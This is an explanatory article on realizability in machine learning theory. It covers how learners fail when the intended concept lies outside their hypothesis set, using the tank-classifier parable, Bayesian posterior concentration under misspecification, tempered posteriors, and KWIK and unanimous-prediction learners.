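# Realizability and the intended concept missing from a learner's hypothesis set

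## How a learner notices ambiguity, and the assumption it makes

Realizability is the assumption, in machine learning theory, that the set of rules a learning system can consider includes the rule it is supposed to learn. The assumption is important when a person teaches a system by example, because a finite set of examples nearly always fits more than one rule. The system has to find out which of those rules is the intended concept, the one the person has in mind. A natural way is to keep several rules that fit the examples, look for new cases on which they disagree, and ask the person about those cases. This works only if the intended concept is one of the rules the system keeps.

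### The tank classifier

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell the usual illustration in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). It is a parable in which the US Army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They find that all the pictures of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all the pictures of US tanks from a cloudy one, so the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

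This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the story through its retellings and finds that they contradict one another on the decade, the country, the number of photographs and what the network had learned to detect, whether clouds, shadows, the time of day or an accident in developing the film. None of them leads to a primary source. The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled standing up at a talk in Los Angeles in about 1963 and suggesting that a network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right.

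Real classifiers have made errors of this type. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network for detecting pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Another classifier, an older kind of system, recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, though a neural network tested on the same collection used the horse itself. Delzer and Bender explain that such errors survive testing because the held-back test pictures often come from the same source as the training pictures and share the same flaw.

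In the parable, sorting by tank type and sorting by brightness both fit every training picture. A learner that considered both rules would find that they give different labels to a picture of a US tank in sunshine. It could ask the person to label such a picture, and that one label would rule out one of the rules.

But asking questions is not enough by itself. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, describes a version of the task in which the learner must tell tanks from empty forest and has found only one idea, illumination. The learner shows the user random fields of pixels at intermediate levels of brightness. The user, who has no idea what is going on, marks each one "not tanks", and the learner concludes that only very sunny pictures count. Its many questions have only refined the wrong idea. The user needed a learner that noticed a second plausible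 idea.

### Hypotheses, candidates and priors

A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. The hypothesis class, written *H*, is the set of all hypotheses a learner can represent and consider. In the smallest useful version of the tank case, *H* has two members, "sort by tank type" and "sort by brightness". The candidates are the hypotheses that the data seen so far has not ruled out.

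If the labels contain no mistakes, a learner can be strict and keep only the hypotheses that match every one of them. These form the version space. In the notation of *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026), adapted slightly, the version space for a set *S* of labelled examples is

V(S) = { h ∈ H : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in S }.

After training, V(S) contains both the tank-type rule and the brightness rule. The first Soviet tank would have eliminated a third rule, "every tank is American".

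Many learners also start with a prior, a weighting of hypotheses set before any data arrive. Suppose a learner gives the brightness rule nine times the weight of the tank-type rule because brightness is simpler. Both rules predict every training label equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio at nine to one no matter how many sunny Soviet tanks and cloudy American ones the learner sees. Only a picture for which the two rules make different predictions can change the ratio.

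Realizability has a stronger and a weaker form. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses the stronger one, which requires that C ⊆ H, where *C* is the set of concepts that might be the true one and *H* is the learner's hypothesis set. Whichever concept the person has in mind, the learner then has it too. The weaker form fixes one concept and one source of inputs, and requires only that some hypothesis in *H* make no errors on inputs from that source. Diochnos points out that such a hypothesis can still differ from the concept on other inputs. In the tank case, brightness makes no errors as long as Soviet tanks appear only in sunshine and US tanks only under cloud. A learner that has brightness but no notion of tank types therefore passes the weaker test but fails the stronger one, and it can make errors when the weather changes. The stronger form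 matters for a learner that will meet new conditions, so "misspecification" here means that the stronger form fails.

The agnostic setting drops the realizability assumption. The learner should instead find a hypothesis whose error rate is within a small margin ε of the lowest error rate in *H*. This target is more realistic, but the lowest error rate in *H* may still be high. If a fifth of future photographs show tanks in the "wrong" weather, and *H* contains nothing better than brightness, then an agnostic learner can meet the target while misclassifying slightly more than a fifth of the pictures.

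### Why agreement among candidates looks safe

Under realizability, if every hypothesis in the version space gives the same answer on a new picture, that answer is right. The intended concept starts out in *H*, and correct labels never contradict it, so it stays in the version space. It is therefore one of the hypotheses that give that answer.

A branch of learning theory rests on this argument. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes perfect selective classification, in which a learner may abstain but every answer it gives must be correct. The well-known strategy is to answer when the version space is unanimous and abstain otherwise. Since the argument guarantees that these answers are correct, theorists can concentrate on how often the learner has to abstain.

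Without realizability, the argument fails at its first step. Agreement among the remaining candidates then shows only that the hypothesis class contains no surviving alternative, which may be due to the class rather than the picture. If all the candidates give the same wrong answer, a learner that relies on disagreement will not detect the error.

Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, starts from a trained network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, and considers every final-stage classifier that fits a few labels and whose output does not change too abruptly between similar pictures. The method labels a new picture only if all those classifiers agree on it. On a standard test collection of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, 50 well-chosen labels were enough to force an answer on about 80 percent of the pictures. Khosravani notes that this certifies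 only agreement within the class, and that correctness needs further assumptions, for example that the categories are well separated in the network's numbers. Khosravani also sets the constraints so that the classifier the system has already trained satisfies them. The version space therefore always has at least one member, but it may not contain the intended concept.

### The 2016 statement of the problem

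Taylor and colleagues wrote their survey at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. The tank classifier problem is the first of the survey's eight research topics, under the name "inductive ambiguity identification". The goal is to train systems to detect when the training data leave the classification of a new case badly underdetermined, and to tell someone. Taylor and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. A method whose sets of possible answers contain the truth 95 percent of the time would not be enough, because a single error could be highly undesirable in some settings.

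Part of the motivation came from the idea of teaching a machine what people value. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a training set in which happy human beings are rated high and human suffering is rated low. The simplest generalization may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, in which case cheap animatronic puppets would score very well. It may not occur to anyone to include a puppet with a low rating, so the system has to find the dimensions its data don't cover and ask about them. Soares adds that it has to ask about the right ones. He describes a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and the programmers lose interest long before it asks whether brains are necessary.

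Taylor and colleagues considered several existing approaches, and each depends on what the learner can represent. A Bayesian classifier with a variable for how far light levels matter would automatically become unsure about a US tank in sunshine, but "the trick is having the right variables". An active learner, which picks its own examples for a person to label, can find the picture that separates the hypotheses if it has them. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner answers only when its plausible hypotheses agree, has the same limitation, and the survey describes realizability as a strong assumption of that framework. Taylor says more bluntly in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a talk, that the actual universe will not be in the hypothesis class, "since your hypotheses need to fit in your head".

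In the survey, Taylor and colleagues call instead for a learner that notices when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, and flags its predictions as potentially flawed. A learner can detect disagreement among its hypotheses by comparing them with one another, without any new labels, but to discover that all of them are wrong it needs evidence from outside the set. Taylor and colleagues proposed this as a research direction and did not have a procedure for it.

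### Three ways to miss the intended concept

The right hypothesis can be "missing" in several different situations. These are easy to confuse because in each one the learner may give a confident answer that the person would not endorse.

**The hypothesis class cannot represent the intended concept.** A learner that receives only the average brightness of each photograph cannot express a rule for tank type. More data or a better training method would only help it choose among rules that are all wrong. Fixing this requires changing what the learner can express, by adding features or enlarging the class.

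**A learner can fail to find the true rule even when its hypothesis class contains it.** LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that this happens in a simple network. Each input is a list of *d* entries, all +1 or −1. The true label depends on whether the first two entries match, and four artificial neurons can compute this rule exactly. The third entry is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a small share of the examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar train a much larger network by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. As *d* grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100 percent on inputs where the shortcut matches the label and to zero on inputs where it doesn't. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if there were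 no shortcut.

The proof requires λ to shrink as *d* grows. When λ stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule while keeping the shortcut. A strict version-space learner with both rules in its hypothesis set would discard the shortcut at the first example that contradicted it, but the network can be trained on many such examples and still rely on the shortcut.

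Training several networks and comparing their answers may not help either. According to *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), changing the architecture, the training settings or the random starting point has no effect on the preference for simple patterns, so separately trained networks may all learn the same shortcut. A Bayesian learner can fail similarly if its prior gives the intended concept almost no weight. The remedy here is to change the prior, the training procedure or the data, because the hypothesis class already contains the right rule and enlarging it would not help. For instance, image classifiers are now commonly trained on randomly brightened and darkened copies of each picture, which makes brightness a poor shortcut without adding to the rules the network can represent.

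**The person's intention does not settle the case.** Suppose the army captures a Soviet tank, refits it with an American gun and engine, and puts a US crew in it. The person who labelled the photographs may never have considered how to classify such a tank. Soares gives a deeper example, in which programmers define diamond by its carbon atoms and the system then adopts a physics where atoms are not basic objects. Later work calls such breakdowns "model splintering". The person has to decide how to extend the concept, because there is no existing answer that a larger hypothesis class or a better training method could recover.

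### The tank case without tank type

We can show the effect of an inadequate hypothesis class by removing the right hypothesis, so that the learner can measure only brightness and contrast. Sunny photographs are bright and have hard shadows, which give them high contrast, while cloudy ones are dim and have low contrast. The learner's two rules are "bright means Soviet" and "high contrast means Soviet". The table shows the answers from both rules and from the intended concept, which the learner lacks.

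| Picture | Intended concept (not in the class) | Brightness rule | Contrast rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny (training) | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet |
| US tank, cloudy (training) | US | US | US |
| US tank, bright haze | US | Soviet | US |
| US tank, sunny | US | Soviet | Soviet |
| Soviet tank, cloudy | Soviet | US | US |

The brightness rule and the contrast rule both fit the training pictures, so both are in the version space. The learner appears suitably cautious, and even asks about a picture that the two rules label differently, a tank in bright haze, where the picture is bright but has low contrast. The person truthfully answers "US", so the learner drops the brightness rule and keeps the contrast rule. With only one rule left, it asks no more questions, and it mislabels every US tank in sunshine and every Soviet tank under cloud.

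A label for the sunny US tank would have removed both rules and left the version space empty, a clear sign that something is wrong with the hypothesis class. But both rules classify that picture the same way, so the learner doesn't ask about it and gets the label only if the person volunteers it.

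## Why growing confidence does not show that any candidate is right

A strict version-space learner runs out of candidates once the labels have contradicted all of them. Many learners never reach that point, because they allow for noise. Their hypotheses give each label a probability, so a hypothesis that a label contradicts loses weight but is not eliminated. Bayes' rule then rescales the weights so that they add up to one, even if every hypothesis is wrong. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight usually goes to a single hypothesis.

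Suppose the brightness and contrast rules each allow a 10 percent chance that any given label is a mistake. A label that agrees with a rule multiplies the rule's weight by 0.9, and a label that contradicts it multiplies the weight by 0.1. The person now labels 200 varied pictures, of which brightness gets 60 wrong and contrast gets 50 wrong. Each of brightness's ten extra mistakes divides its weight relative to contrast's by nine. If the two rules started with equal weights, the odds are now 9¹⁰ to one, or about 3.5 billion to one, in favour of contrast. The learner is practically certain of contrast, even though it mislabels a quarter of the pictures.

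### Where the weight goes

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence determines which wrong hypothesis wins. If the data really come from a distribution P₀, and a hypothesis describes them by a distribution P, the divergence is

D(P₀‖P) = Σ P₀(x) log( P₀(x) / P(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible observations x. This is the average amount by which the log-probability under the truth exceeds the log-probability under the hypothesis. It is zero only when the two distributions match, and infinite when the hypothesis rules out something that can happen. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

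With two candidates, each observation x adds log(P₁(x)/P₂(x)) to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights. On average it adds D(P₀‖P₂) − D(P₀‖P₁), because the part that depends only on the truth, P₀, cancels. The log-odds therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of observations, in favour of the candidate with the smaller divergence. The average rate depends only on the difference between the two divergences, so candidates at 5.02 and 5.09 nats from the truth separate as fast, on average, as candidates at 0.02 and 0.09.

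Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied the general case. The posterior is the weighting of hypotheses after the data. Berk showed that, under certain conditions, it ends up confined to a set of hypotheses, the "asymptotic carrier", which may contain more than one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to very large hypothesis classes. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed source P₀, and that some hypothesis P* in the class has the smallest divergence from P₀, with that divergence finite. The posterior weight on all hypotheses more than any chosen distance from P* then tends to zero, provided that

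- the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of P*, meaning the hypotheses that predict the data almost as well as P* does;
- the class is not too complex, in the sense that a finite number of statistical tests can separate P* from the hypotheses far away from it;
- a technical condition holds that stops any hypothesis from giving the observed data vastly more probability, on average, than P* does.

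None of these conditions requires P* to be close to the truth. The second and third still matter because, as *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by example, prior weight near P* is not enough by itself.

### Two coins

A learner believes that a coin comes up heads with probability either 0.3 or 0.6, and gives the two equal weight. The coin is fair. The divergences from the truth are 0.087 nats for 0.3 and 0.020 nats for 0.6, so each flip adds 0.067 on average to the log-odds for 0.6. After 200 flips the expected log-odds are about 13.4, which is odds of more than 600,000 to one. The flips still favour 0.3 in about 7 percent of runs at that point, but in fewer than one run in a thousand after 1,000 flips. By then the learner is almost always nearly certain that the probability is 0.6, which is still wrong by 0.1.

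Suppose a coin is fair and the learner's only candidates for its probability of heads are 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally far from the truth. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) works out this case exactly. Every head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5 and every tail divides them by 1.5, so the log-odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. A lead of 12 is enough to push one candidate above 99 percent. After 10,000 flips, only about 9 percent of runs leave both candidates between 1 and 99 percent, and after a million flips fewer than 1 percent do. The learner is nearly certain of 0.4 in about half of the runs and of 0.6 in the other half, although the data contain no information favoring either. With more flips, the near-certainty can reverse. Berk had already noted that the posterior need not converge at all when the carrier contains several hypotheses.

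An exact tie is rare in practice, but a near tie causes similar trouble for a long time. Yang and Zhu replace 0.4 with 0.42, which is slightly closer to the truth than 0.6 and so must eventually receive nearly all the weight. After 1,000 flips, 14.8 percent of runs still put more than 99 percent of the weight on the worse candidate, 0.6. The risk of such a result stays above 1 percent until about 11,600 flips. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem does not arise between 0.4 and 0.42, because both are below the truth.

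Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a puzzle in evolutionary biology. Bayesian analyses of DNA routinely give family trees of species a probability close to 100 percent, but researchers sometimes get different trees from protein sequences and from the DNA that encodes them, each with very high probability, even though those trees cannot all be right.

### What the spread of the weights measures

Bayes' rule divides each hypothesis's score by the total for all hypotheses. If every hypothesis made the data a thousand times less likely, that factor would cancel and the posterior would not change. The spread of the posterior therefore measures uncertainty about which candidate is best, not how well that candidate fits the data. After 10,000 flips, the log-likelihood of a "fair coin" hypothesis would typically be about 200 nats higher than that of 0.6, but the learner in the example has no such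 hypothesis, so it would need a separate test of fit to discover the problem.

The spread can mislead even as a measure of doubt about which candidate is best. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that, for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters and under regularity conditions, the posterior takes the shape of a normal curve around an estimate of the nearest parameter value. The curve's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, but it comes from the model's own assumptions. If the model assumes that measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the real figure is 10, the learner's 95 percent interval for the mean contains the true mean only about 16 percent of the time, however large the sample.

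Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar overconfidence in published research. A well-known macroeconomics study had compared nine versions of a model of the economy and given one a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the original data to make 1,000 artificial datasets. In 35 percent of them, some version's probability passed 0.99, but which version it was varied among five. They also reanalysed a brain-imaging study that had given a probability of 1.00, to two decimal places, that sound enters a speech network through one particular region. Some resamples conclusively supported another region. Their mathematical analysis, for linear regression, traces the problem to models that approximate the truth in very different ways, have a lot of flexibility they do not share, or underestimate how variable the data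 are. The risk is greater when models are badly misspecified, because they have more room to differ from one another.

### More data, and when the nearest hypothesis is good enough

More data reduces the influence of the prior, but it generally does not reduce the effect of a misspecified model, as Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out in a review. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, separate a predictor's squared error into parts. One is the gap between the truth and the best predictor in the class, which no training data can change. Another is the gap between that best predictor and the one the learner has actually found, and this is the part that a larger sample usually shrinks. (The third part depends on whether the two gaps point in the same direction.)

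Data of a different kind can change which hypothesis is nearest to the truth. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a learner that fits a straight line y = βx to data whose true average is x². If the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the nearest line has slope 0.75 and is never off by more than 0.25 there. At x = 4, that line predicts 3, but the true average is 16. A million more points between 0 and 1 would only make the learner more certain of the 0.75 slope.

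The nearest hypothesis is still good enough for some purposes. The learner that settled on 0.6 is right that heads comes up more than 40 percent of the time. If it bets on heads at even money, however, it expects to gain 20 cents per dollar, but its average gain is zero. Linear regression has more general assurances. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, explain that the KL-nearest linear model also has the lowest expected squared error, and that if the size of the noise is adjustable, the model correctly predicts how large its squared error will be. If the class contains the true average relationship and only the assumption about the noise is wrong, the nearest model has that relationship right.

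There is no such assurance for classification in general. KL divergence heavily penalizes a hypothesis for giving a very low probability to something that happens. Suppose one rule is right on 95 percent of pictures but always assigns its answer a probability of 99.999 percent, while another is right on 80 percent and assigns its answer 80 percent. The second is nearer to the truth in KL divergence, by about 0.08 nats, so the weight shifts to it, although it makes four times as many mistakes. Jewson describes methods that replace the log-probability in Bayes' rule with another measure of loss, such as the number of misclassified cases. These methods change which hypothesis counts as nearest, but the learner still has to choose from the same class.

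### Tempering the update

The best-known repair makes the learner update more slowly. It raises the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power η, called the learning rate:

new weight of h ∝ prior weight of h × P_h(data)^η.

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayes' rule, and setting η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. For values in between, statisticians call the result a tempered or generalized posterior.

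Grünwald and van Ommen wanted to fix cases where the posterior fails to find even the nearest hypothesis. In one of their experiments, a coin flip decides the type of each data point. On heads, the input is a random number between −1 and 1 and the output is pure noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The learner considers polynomials of degree up to 50 and wrongly assumes that the noise is the same everywhere. The right curve, a flat line at zero, is in the class and has substantial prior weight. Even so, the ordinary posterior in their experiments moved to increasingly complex models as the sample grew, and it predicted badly. This does not contradict the convergence theorems, because their conditions fail here. In the published version (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017), they attribute the failure to "hypercompression", in which a blend of poor hypotheses gives the data a higher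 probability than the nearest single hypothesis does, so the weight stays on the poor ones.

The SafeBayes algorithm chooses η from the data. For each trial value, it goes through the data in order, forms the tempered posterior from the points so far, and computes the log loss of each hypothesis on the next point, averaged over that posterior. It keeps the η with the lowest total loss. Because it scores hypotheses individually, it doesn't reward a mixture that predicts well when the hypotheses in it predict badly on their own. In the polynomial experiment, it chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted well.

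Tempering doesn't help with the coins, because it only makes confidence grow more slowly. With η = ½, the expected log-odds for 0.6 over 0.3 are 6.7 after 200 flips instead of 13.4, but they reach 13.4 after 400. SafeBayes is unlikely to slow the update here anyway, since it picks a small η only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. It can help a learner reach the nearest hypothesis, but that hypothesis may still be wrong.

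*Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) applied a version of SafeBayes to models of networks. The best η was below 1 on every real network tested, which suggests that misspecification is common. There are now many ways to choose η, and *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that they serve different goals. Some aim at good predictions and others at intervals of the right width. According to *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026), a comparison by Wu and Martin found that no single method resolves severe misspecification in every case. Jewson adds that a single η cannot in general correct the interval widths for all of a model's parameters at once.

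A newer proposal is designed to keep the posterior spread out. In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) score the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, whereas Bayes' rule scores each hypothesis separately. With coins of 0.3 and 0.6, the weights then settle at one third and two thirds, because that average predicts heads with probability exactly 0.5. The remaining spread is a sign that no single candidate fits. These weights are harder to compute, since there is no simple rule for updating them one observation at a time. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) offers an approximation that works with more of the standard sampling algorithms.

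This works only if some average of the candidates is closer to the truth than the best single candidate. If the candidates are 0.6 and 0.7, every average of them is further from 0.5 than 0.6 is, so the weight again concentrates on 0.6 and the warning sign disappears. McLatchie and colleagues call this case "trivial" misspecification, but the error is still 0.1. The tank learner has the same problem with US tanks in sunshine. If every candidate labels them "Soviet", so does every weighted average.

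## Learners that answer only when all candidates agree

A strict version-space learner does not weight its candidates, and it can output "I don't know" whenever they disagree. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gave this idea its standard form, KWIK learning.

The KWIK framework was meant for systems that learn by acting, whose own choices determine what they observe. In the paper's opening example, an agent repeatedly crosses a small network by one of three routes. The cost of each stretch depends on known features and unknown weights. The agent tries the middle route, which costs 13, and fits weights to what it has seen. One natural fit gives a cost of 14 for each of the other two routes, so the agent takes the middle route forever, although the top one costs only 12. A KWIK learner would detect that its data leave the cost of one stretch on the top route undetermined,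 and would try that route to find out.

### The protocol and the enumeration algorithm

Li and colleagues describe learning as a game. The learner and the environment both know the hypothesis class *H*, an accuracy margin ε and a permitted failure rate δ. The environment picks a target function h* from *H*, and may pick the most awkward one. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The environment chooses an input x, again as awkwardly as it likes.
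2. The learner gives an answer ŷ or says "I don't know", written ⊥.
3. If the learner answers, ŷ must be within ε of the true value y = h*(x). A single answer outside that margin makes the whole run a failure. The learner does not see y.
4. If the learner says ⊥, it sees y, or a noisy observation of y.

A run may fail with probability at most δ, and the number of ⊥s must stay below a bound fixed in advance. For a coin of unknown bias, the learner can output ⊥ for 185 flips and then answer with the observed frequency of heads, which is within 0.1 of the true probability at least 95 percent of the time.

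With yes/no labels and no noise, every answer must be correct. The enumeration algorithm achieves this for any finite class. It starts with the version space V equal to *H*. If all hypotheses in V give the same answer for an input, the algorithm gives that answer. If they differ, it outputs ⊥, receives the label, and removes every hypothesis that answered otherwise. Each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis, because two different answers cannot both match the label. Disagreement requires at least two hypotheses, so the algorithm outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times.

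Balsubramani (2015) explains in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that the answers are sure to be right because realizability keeps the target in the version space. The bound on the number of ⊥s does not depend on realizability. Li and colleagues require it to hold even when the target lies outside *H*, though they note that the answers need not be accurate in that case. A KWIK learner with the wrong hypothesis class therefore still has to stop asking after a fixed number of questions.

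### Three patrons in a bar

Li and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a bar that has *n* regular patrons, including one instigator and one peacemaker. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who is who. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the enumeration algorithm outputs ⊥ at most 89 times. A learner that memorized the outcome for each possible group of patrons might need examples of all 1,024.

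With three patrons, A, B and C, there are six hypotheses. Suppose A and B dislike each other, and a fight breaks out exactly when both are present. The bar then has no instigator or peacemaker, so none of the six hypotheses matches this rule.

A comes in alone. The two hypotheses in which A is the instigator predict a fight and the other four do not, so the learner outputs ⊥. No fight happens, and the learner drops those two. Then B comes in alone. The learner again outputs ⊥, no fight happens, and it drops the two hypotheses in which B is the instigator. C is the instigator in both remaining hypotheses, which differ only on whether A or B keeps the peace.

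| Group | What happens | C instigates, A keeps the peace | C instigates, B keeps the peace | Learner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no fight | no fight | no fight | right |
| B | no fight | no fight | no fight | right |
| C | no fight | fight | fight | wrong |
| A, B | fight | no fight | no fight | wrong |
| A, C | no fight | no fight | fight | "I don't know" |
| B, C | no fight | fight | no fight | "I don't know" |
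| A, B, C | fight | no fight | no fight | wrong |

If A and B come in together, the learner predicts a quiet evening. If A and C come in, it outputs ⊥, receives the label "no fight", and is left with the hypothesis that A is the peacemaker. This third label does more harm than good, because the learner now gets {A, C} right but also predicts a fight for {B, C}, where it would previously have output ⊥. Its one remaining hypothesis is wrong on four of the seven non-empty groups, and it will never output ⊥ again.

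The learner was wrong about the full group {A, B, C} before it saw any labels. All six hypotheses predict peace for that group because the peacemaker is always present, so the learner would never ask about it, whatever the order of arrivals.

The labels also eliminated the best available hypotheses. "A instigates, C keeps the peace" is wrong only on {A} and {A, B, C}, but the learner dropped it after the first label. After the second label, it dropped an equally good hypothesis in which B instigates.

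### Why the missing label never arrives

As with the sunny US tank, the candidates' agreement stops the question, and without the question there is no label to break the agreement.

With yes/no labels, the learner cannot escape this loop. It asks only when the candidates disagree, so at least one candidate survives either answer. Li and colleagues' algorithm checks for an empty version space, which would prove that the target is outside *H*, but with only two labels the version space never becomes empty. With three or more labels it can, for example if the candidates are split between "Soviet" and "US" and the person answers "British".

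An unrequested label can break the loop. If the owner mentions that A and B fought last night, this contradicts both candidates in the table and empties the version space. The label could also come from a random audit, or from consequences that the learner observes anyway. A real bar owner would see the fight whatever the prediction was. The KWIK protocol doesn't provide such feedback, and neither does a person who trusts the learner's answers and stops checking them.

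If the class had also contained the rule "a fight needs both A and B", that rule would have been consistent with the first two labels and predicted a fight for {A, B}. The learner would then have requested the label for that group, which would have left only the true rule.

### Unanimous prediction on real questions

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, applied the same idea to language and called it the "unanimity principle". Their task was to turn a question such as "area of Ohio" into a formal query, area(OH), that a database can run. In their basic model, word order doesn't matter and each word contributes the same symbols wherever it appears. "Ohio" contributes OH, and "of" contributes nothing. A hypothesis maps every word to the symbols it contributes. The training examples pair whole questions with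 whole queries without showing which word produced which symbol, so many mappings may fit.

The guarantee again depends on the true mapping being one of those that fit the data. No method that is always right can answer more questions than this one, because on any other question two mappings that fit the data give different answers, and either might be the true one.

There can be infinitely many such mappings, but Khani and colleagues found that checking two is enough. They allow fractional contributions, which makes the set of consistent mappings a solid shape with no holes or dents. They choose one mapping from its interior and a second at random from a small ball around the first. If both give the same output for a question, then with probability 1 every consistent mapping does. This works because, if the consistent mappings differ on a question, those that match the first one's output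 form a slice with no thickness, and a random point has zero probability of landing on it. Allowing fractions adds mappings to the set, so the learner may abstain more often, but this cannot introduce an error.

The learner can thus answer some questions it has never seen. For example, it can work out "area of Ohio" from "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa" by adding and subtracting the examples.

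Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. Every answer the system gave was correct, even though real language violates the model's assumptions. It recovered the right symbols for 70 percent of the test questions and the complete query for 59 percent. The best conventional parser at the time had precision and recall of 91.1 percent, with no guarantee that its answers were correct.

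The choice of units helps explain why the false assumptions did no damage in the experiment. In GeoQuery, "largest" means *longest* for a river and *biggest* for a city. If the units were single words, training on "largest city", "city" and "river" would force every mapping to translate "largest river" with the symbol for *biggest*, a unanimous error. Khani and colleagues instead used pairs of adjacent words, so "largest river" has its own entry, and a learner that has never seen the pair abstains.

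They also removed training examples that the best-fitting mapping could not reproduce exactly. They could do this because they had labels for all 600 training questions from the start, including those that a KWIK learner would never have asked about. They also let words make negative contributions. This larger class of mappings suited GeoQuery better, because one symbol appears in every query except those for questions that contain a proper noun, and a proper noun can cancel that symbol by contributing minus one of it. The larger class also left more room for candidates to disagree, and so for the learner to abstain.

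Finally, the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the test was unlikely to contain many unfamiliar constructions. About 200 answers without an error are also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.5 percent. The method did keep perfect precision on deliberately unrepresentative inputs, but Khani and colleagues had generated that data artificially from a mapping inside the class. The GeoQuery result is good evidence that unanimity can work when researchers have found and repaired the worst faults in their hypothesis class, but it provides little evidence about how unanimity handles faults they haven't noticed.

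### When the class is only nearly right

Li and colleagues left open the case where the target is outside *H*. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) studied this case in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, allowing some approximation error between the target and *H*.

The accuracy requirement then has to loosen as well. Suppose the only hypothesis predicts 0.5 for every input, and the truth at each input can be anything between 0.4 and 0.6. A learner that must always be within 0.05 of the truth has to ask about every input, because knowing the truth at one input doesn't help predict it at the others. If each input has 20 yes/no features, that means more than a million questions, and each additional feature doubles that number.

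A more workable standard ties the permitted error to D, the largest gap between the truth and the nearest hypothesis. It requires

|ŷ − y| ≤ rD + ε,

where r is a fixed factor. For a finite class without noise, a small change to the enumeration algorithm achieves this with r = 2 and ε = 0, provided that the learner knows D. The learner keeps every hypothesis that has come within D of every label. If the candidates' answers span no more than 2D, it answers with the midpoint. The nearest hypothesis is then within D of the midpoint and within D of the truth, so the answer is off by at most 2D. If the answers span more than 2D, the learner says ⊥. The label cannot be within D of both the highest and the lowest answer, so at least one candidate goes. The bound of |H| − 1 still holds.

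Infinite classes are harder, even simple ones. If the target is exactly linear in *d* features, a KWIK learner needs at most *d* labels, because it can compute the value of any further input as a linear combination of the labels it has seen. Small departures from linearity can cause large errors in these computed values. Suppose the learner has labels for the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) and now receives (0, 1), which is 100 times their difference. If each label departs from the linear rule by up to 0.1, the computed value can be off by about 20. To stay accurate, the learner must request labels for many inputs whose values it could have computed if the target were exactly linear.

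Szita and Szepesvári found that agnostic KWIK learning can be substantially slower than standard KWIK learning even on simple problems, though an efficient agnostic learner still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (2020) considers a related problem, in which an agent in a system without randomness estimates the long-run value of its actions from a list of features. If the best values are exactly linear in the features, the agent can find the best behaviour in a polynomial number of trial runs. If the approximation error is large enough, any algorithm needs exponentially many runs to find behaviour that is even close to the best.

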